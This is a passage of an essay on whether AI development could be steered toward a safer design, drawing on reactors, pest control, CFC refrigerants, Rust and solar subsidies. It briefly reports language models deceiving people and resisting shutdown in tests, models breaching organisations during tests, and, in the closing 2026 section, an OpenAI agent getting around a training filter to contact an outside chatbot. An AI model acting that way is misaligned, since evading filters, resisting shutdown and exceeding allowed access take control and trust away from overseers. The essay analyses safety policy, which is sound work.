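Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and sorted them into four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these areas is mainly about competition between designs. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it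 can show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

In one of the works she reviews, from 2022, Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. A good guardrail from LawZero could have this effect if companies took it as permission to release riskier agents.

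### Could language models be the safer design?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of "brain-like" AI, supports Adam Marblestone's view that developers may have been lucky to commercialise language models first. Byrnes expects a later kind of AI to learn continually from its own experience. It would try out plans in a world model, as LeCun's design would, and choose the one with the highest expected reward.

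People learn partly this way too, but they are born with social instincts that make kindness and approval feel rewarding. Nobody knows how to program an equivalent. Byrnes expects a capable learner without one to treat people as obstacles or as means to an end. Language models partly avoid this problem by imitating people, as Marblestone also argues. If this is right, replacing language models with these agents would mean adopting a more dangerous design.

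Bengio and colleagues disagree about imitation, which they think is one way a model acquires unwanted goals. They cite tests in which language models deceived people or resisted shutdown. These tests are good evidence that language models can be unsafe, but not that another design would be safer. Nobody has compared systems that learn by imitation with equally capable systems that learn in other ways.

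The two sides agree more about reinforcement learning, which both consider dangerous when it rewards a capable system for outcomes. Developers have been adding more of it to language models since the first reasoning models. Any safety advantage from imitation may therefore shrink, even if no rival design replaces the language model.

### What reactor advocates could show

Advocates of the abandoned reactors had run working prototypes before their programmes ended, but most of the AI proposals have not yet produced one.

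| Design | Best working demonstration | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Molten salt reactor | 8 MW experiment at Oak Ridge | Breeding, and decades of operation |
| Sodium-cooled reactor | EBR-II, 62.5 MW of heat, in two tests at full power | Boiling sodium in a large core |
| AI services | Narrow systems in everyday use | Whether together they could replace general agents |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Verified software on a helicopter | Proofs about AI acting among people |
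| Scientist AI | No complete system | Accuracy, cost and safety in practice |
| Model raising | No model trained this way | Whether the values would last |

On this evidence, AI does not yet have a safer paradigm that could lose to the established one. It has several research ideas that might lead to one, and developers could fail to find out whether they do because they put nearly all their effort elsewhere. That would be a loss, but a different one from abandoning a design that works. The most ambitious proposals resemble what Rickover called academic reactors, in that they look simple and cheap partly because nobody has built them.

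AI researchers have an advantage over reactor builders because a small model costs far less than a small reactor. LawZero could train a small predictor and compare it with a language model of the same size for accuracy, cost and honesty. A good result would justify a larger test but would not settle whether the design is safe, because a small model may be unable to carry out the long, coordinated deception that worries Bengio. EBR-II's small size similarly limited what its tests could show.

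## Bringing in a safer technology on purpose

AI researchers have several ideas for safer designs but no working rival to the language model, so someone would have to pay to develop one and then persuade laboratories to use it. AI safety writers disagree about whether this is realistic. In an online discussion in 2025, the researcher Abram Demski argued for developing safer kinds of AI so that the leading laboratories would have something to switch to. He thought the laboratories would take signs of danger in their current models more seriously if they had less to give up by acting on them.

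Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anybody could steer the field towards a quite different, safer paradigm. He thought it would be very hard to make one competitive enough, and he had more hope for other ways of reducing the risk. He wasn't assuming that powerful AI would come from simply enlarging today's models.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel agreed, and said that people propose the same plan in other fields. A technology benefits its users but harms the public, so reformers want to develop a replacement that works on a different principle. The replacement would do the same job without the harm, but would be slightly less competitive. He suspected that such plans appeal because they sound admirable, and that their supporters overestimate how much anyone can influence technology. For example, plastic billiard balls spared elephants, but they replaced ivory ones mainly because they were far cheaper.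 He asked for a case in which people had deliberately moved to a safer but less competitive technology.

Several people replied that governments cause this all the time, since almost every product has to meet safety standards that make it more expensive. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that he meant directing research towards a different kind of design, not regulating an existing one. Another participant compared AI to explosives. Early chemists could make only a few explosives, some of which went off by accident, but as they invented more, they found some that were both stable and powerful. The trade-off between safety and performance may therefore shrink as engineers get more designs to choose from. The same participant warned that such a long search might not be possible with AI, because a bad enough failure could leave nobody able to try again.

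Pest control, refrigerants, programming languages and solar power are all possible answers to Gietelink Oldenziel's challenge, though none fits it perfectly.

### Pest control: farmers who can't switch alone

Many farmers spray chemicals on a fixed timetable to kill every pest in a field. Integrated pest management instead relies on crop rotation, the pest's natural enemies and regular inspection. It accepts some damage when preventing it would cost more than the lost crop. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, list the problems with chemicals: pests become resistant, useful insects die, and the sprays can harm people and the environment. Rachel Carson recommended biological control in *Silent Spring* in 1962. More than 30 years later, chemicals were still dominant, and Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, tried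 to explain why. (This is the same Robin Cowan who studied reactors.)

Part of the answer is that neighbouring farms affect each other. As *Path Dependence* summarises the argument, pesticide drifting in from nearby fields often makes the integrated method impossible. Predatory insects also move between fields, so each farmer does best by using the same method as the farms around them.

Suppose a valley has ten farms. A farmer who sprays earns 100, whatever the others do. A farmer who uses the integrated method earns 40, plus 10 for each other farm that uses it. If all ten switch, each earns

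40 + 9 × 10 = 130

but a farmer who switches alone earns only 40. Switching pays only if at least seven other farms do it too, since 40 + 7 × 10 = 110. So everybody keeps spraying, although everybody would earn more if they all stopped.

Chemicals also require less learning from the farmer. A chemical company does most of its research before it sells anything, and the farmer buys a finished product. An integrated programme has to suit the crop, region and climate, so the farmer has to work out more of it and may lose money in the first seasons. Wolff and Recke cite an estimate from Cowan and Gunby that spending on research into chemical control had been about five times the spending on biological control.

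Lock-in is not the only explanation for why farmers still use chemical control. Wolff and Recke point out that farmers do not pay for the harm their sprays do to other people. Chemical companies also promote products they can sell, whereas nobody earns much by promoting crop rotation. Wolff and Recke explain how a worse method could last, but they assume, rather than prove, that chemical control is worse for society.

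Some remedies let users share the work of learning. A growers' association can pay for one scouting service to inspect all its members' fields. After researchers found that a parasitic insect controlled the woolly apple aphid in North America, more than 25 countries successfully introduced the insect without repeating the discovery.

A shock can also break the lock-in. According to *Path Dependence*, new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes made farmers change methods. By the 1960s the boll weevil was resistant to many pesticides, and American cotton growers commonly sprayed irrigated fields 15 to 20 times a season, according to High Plains Journal's *Boll weevil eradication most successful pest insect elimination program*. Governments, researchers and growers then ran a joint programme that eliminated the weevil from 98 per cent of the American territory it had invaded, and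 growers now use far less insecticide. The programme dealt with whole regions at once, so no farmer had to go first. But growers wanted to be rid of the weevil anyway, so this doesn't show that they would have accepted a loss to protect other people.

### Refrigerants: a treaty before the replacement was on sale

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were themselves a safer technology when manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in the 1930s. They do not burn and are barely toxic, whereas earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide are poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Buyers had little reason to pay more for a refrigerator that spared the ozone layer, since almost all the benefit would go to other people.

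Chemical companies looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s, but most of this work slowed around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody was yet making HFC-134a on a large scale, though it became the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Chemists already knew the compound, and it worked in the same kind of machine. The treaty gave companies a guaranteed market, so they built the factories. Governments then tightened the limits, and developed countries agreed to end nearly all CFC production by 1996.

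The safety cost was easy to bear. The new fluid cost several times as much at first and needed a different lubricating oil, but a refrigerator contains very little of it. If a refrigerator holds 150 grams and the price rises from $3 to $15 a kilogram, the extra cost is

0.15 × ($15 − $3) = $1.80.

The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out of it, and richer countries helped pay for the switch away from them in poorer ones. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes too.

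Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. HFC-134a poses a different hazard, because over a century it warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to cut the use of gases like it.

The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample to Gietelink Oldenziel's argument. Governments deliberately replaced a cheaper product with a more expensive one to protect the public. But it is only a partial counterexample, because the new refrigerators worked on the same principle as the old ones, which makes them an evolutionary design in the IAEA's terms.

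### Memory-safe languages: when the safety cost disappears

Programmers who write in C or C++ have to manage the computer's memory themselves. If a program sets aside space for 16 characters, receives 20, and doesn't check the length, the last four overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those four carefully may be able to take control of the device. Rust, a newer language, prevents this kind of error in ordinary code. Its compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and automatic checks catch others while the program runs.

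Google began using Rust in Android, its phone operating system, because of this protection. The number of memory safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these vulnerabilities then fell below 20 per cent of Android's total for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 per cent.

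Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares the languages directly. Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory safety vulnerability, and it fixed that one before release:

1 / 5 = 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines.

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. One bug is a very small sample, but luck could explain only a small part of the difference. If Rust's true rate were one such bug per million lines, Google should have expected five in that much code, and would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of finding one or none. Even that rate is a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. The comparison may still overstate Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had much longer to find bugs in the older code.

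Google expected better security, but was surprised that Rust also saved time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These are the company's own figures, though it limited the comparison to its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews became faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience with Rust. If so, Rust was starting to benefit from the increasing returns that usually protect an established technology.

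Google could also switch gradually, because Rust and C++ can run in the same system. It focused on writing new code in Rust and left much of the old code in place. In 2022 its developers added very little Rust to Android, but in the first nine months of 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines. A utility can't switch reactor designs gradually, because it can't convert part of a light water reactor to molten salt.

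Rust code still needs other protections. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets programmers do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. The one potential vulnerability was in such code. It could have written past the end of its memory, but Android's memory allocator puts guard pages around large blocks of memory, and these would have made the program crash before an attacker could exploit the error.

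Replacing old code has usually been too expensive, but AI may be changing this. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used AI to port it to Rust from Zig, which relies more on the programmer to manage memory. One project can't show what a typical port would cost, and a translated program can contain new errors. Still, if AI makes such ports cheap, lock-in to C and C++ will weaken, because companies won't have to wait until they retire their old code.

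### Solar power: a subsidy and a falling price

Solar panels work on a different principle from coal plants, and they were far more expensive when governments began to support them. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the ordinary price of electricity, and China later supported panel manufacturing on a huge scale. In today's money, the price of panels fell from more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to less than 30 cents by 2024.

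Historically, each doubling of the total number of panels made has cut the price by roughly 20 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings reduce it to

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

of where it started. The early subsidies therefore did more than pay for some expensive electricity. They paid for the experience that made later panels cheap.

In the online discussion, Gietelink Oldenziel called solar power the best example of a deliberate switch but doubted that it had succeeded, since it supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's energy. Another participant replied that renewables had reached about 40 per cent in the European Union. That figure was for electricity, and it included wind and hydroelectric power. Worldwide, solar panels produced about 7 per cent of electricity in 2024. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy that people use, the rest being mostly fuel for vehicles, heating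 and industry, so solar's share of all energy was roughly

0.07 × 0.2 = 1.4 per cent.

Solar power is now a large industry that competes on price in many places, but it is still far from replacing fossil fuels.

Gietelink Oldenziel also thought that prices might have fallen without the subsidies, though this can't be tested. Panels were already sold without subsidies for use on satellites and in remote places, and better methods from the electronics industry would have helped lower prices anyway. But those markets were tiny compared with the one governments created, so the subsidies probably brought cheap panels forward by many years.

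### When can the subsidy stop?

A government can more easily afford to redirect research into a field that will later support itself. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues worked out when a field would do so. In their model, a clean sector and a dirty one supply inputs for the same final product. Researchers choose which sector to work in, and each success improves a machine there by a fixed percentage.

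Three effects determine which choice pays better. Researchers build on earlier work, so the same percentage improvement is worth more in the more advanced sector. That sector also has a larger market for machines if its product is a good substitute for the other one. The third effect favors the less advanced sector, whose product is scarcer and so sells at a higher price. When the two products are good substitutes, the first two effects outweigh the third, and researchers choose the more advanced sector.

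If researchers are equally likely to succeed in either sector, then, leaving out a small correction for the current period's research, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d are the productivity of the clean and dirty sectors, and α is the share of machines in production. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between the two products when their relative price changes.

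Suppose α is 1/3 and ε is 4. The exponent is then 2/3 × 3 = 2. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns only

(1/2)² = 1/4

as much. Without a subsidy everybody works on dirty technology, the gap widens, and clean research becomes even less attractive. To change this, a subsidy has to raise the profit from clean research about fourfold.

Once the subsidy starts, all the researchers move. If clean technology then improves by 10 per cent per period while dirty technology stands still, after eight periods the ratio between them is

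0.5 × 1.1⁸ = 1.07.

Clean technology is now ahead, so researchers stay with it and the government can end the subsidy.

Delay makes this harder. If the government waits five periods while dirty technology improves by 10 per cent each period, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The subsidy must then raise the profit from clean research about tenfold and last 13 periods. Delay also prolongs the slow growth that occurs while researchers improve the less productive technology. With an immediate subsidy, the economy needs four periods to reach the output it could otherwise have reached in one, and with the delay it needs seven.

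A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if the environment starts in good enough condition and the products are strong substitutes (ε of at least 1.5 in this example). If ε is between 1 and 1.5, researchers still move to clean technology, but the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty product, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the two products are complements. A temporary subsidy then has no lasting effect on research, and only an end to economic growth would prevent disaster.

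Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a tax on pollution as well as the research subsidy. The tax reduces the harm now, while the subsidy changes what people invent. A government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it too high.

There is good evidence for the model's claim that money redirects research. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of American patents from 1970 to 1994, which found that energy prices affected how many energy-saving inventions people patented. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), describes ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. It is harder to show that research will stay redirected after the support ends, because many governments still support clean energy.

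### What this means for AI

Under the model, some proposals for safer AI look much more promising than others. A language model trained with different rewards would be a close substitute for today's language models because it could do nearly everything they do. A system that only makes predictions is a poor substitute for an agent that writes and tests software, so a temporary subsidy might improve the predictor a great deal without reducing the demand for agents.

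AI also differs from the model in two ways. In the model's basic version, progress in one sector does not help the other, whereas a new AI design could often reuse the chips, data and software developed for language models, which makes catching up easier. But the government in the model knows which technology is clean, and nobody yet knows which AI design is safest.

**Public funding** is the most direct policy. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that researchers know roughly what an AI experiment of a given size will cost, so the problem is to raise the money. Canada and Germany's support for LawZero and the British government's for ARIA are steps in this direction. A fixed grant loses value quickly, however. If the cost of training a leading model keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a grant that would pay for a whole training run now will pay for only

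1 / 2.4³ ≈ 7 per cent

of one in three years. It would therefore make sense to fund small comparisons of several designs first and to promise much more money to any that do well.

**Liability** would make developers pay for harm to others, but only up to what they own. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $500 million a year. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount that insurers could cover. Liability also rewards every way of reducing harm, including better monitors for language models. This helps if nobody knows which design is best, but liability may do little for a new paradigm that needs years of research before it can compete.

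**Required safety evidence** could work more like the Montreal Protocol, which limited harmful substances without telling manufacturers what to use instead. A regulator could require developers to show that a model will not break out of its test environment, or that investigators can find out why it acted as it did. A company that couldn't provide this evidence would lose some of the commercial benefit of hidden reasoning. But a rule worded to require readable reasoning in English would suit today's language models and might exclude a safer system that works in another way. American reactor rules similarly made things harder for designs without water cooling.

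Accidents can give governments and companies a reason to act, but they don't provide the replacement. The discovery of the ozone hole led to a quick move away from CFCs partly because chemists already had other compounds to try. When pests became resistant, spraying became less useful to farmers, which gave them their own reason to look for another method. An AI accident that mostly harmed outsiders would give developers less reason to change, unless governments or customers put pressure on them.

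### How laboratories responded to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and several smaller incidents were an early test of this. OpenAI moved to contain the agents involved. In *Path to Astra* (2026) it described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

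In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

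These decisions show that laboratories will give up some speed after an accident. But containment and outside evaluation add safety to the existing design, and a pause only delays the next model. As of early October, neither company had announced that it would stop building agents from language models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic released another such model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

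This response is consistent with Greenblatt's doubts, since both companies tried to make their existing approach safer instead of looking for another. The response is weaker evidence that steering is impossible, because neither company had a tested alternative to adopt. Refrigerator makers in 1987 were in a better position because they knew of a compound that would work in nearly the same machine. The closest equivalents in AI are probably changes to how developers train language models, such as rewarding sound reasoning steps or limiting hidden reasoning, which a laboratory could introduce when it restarts a paused training run.
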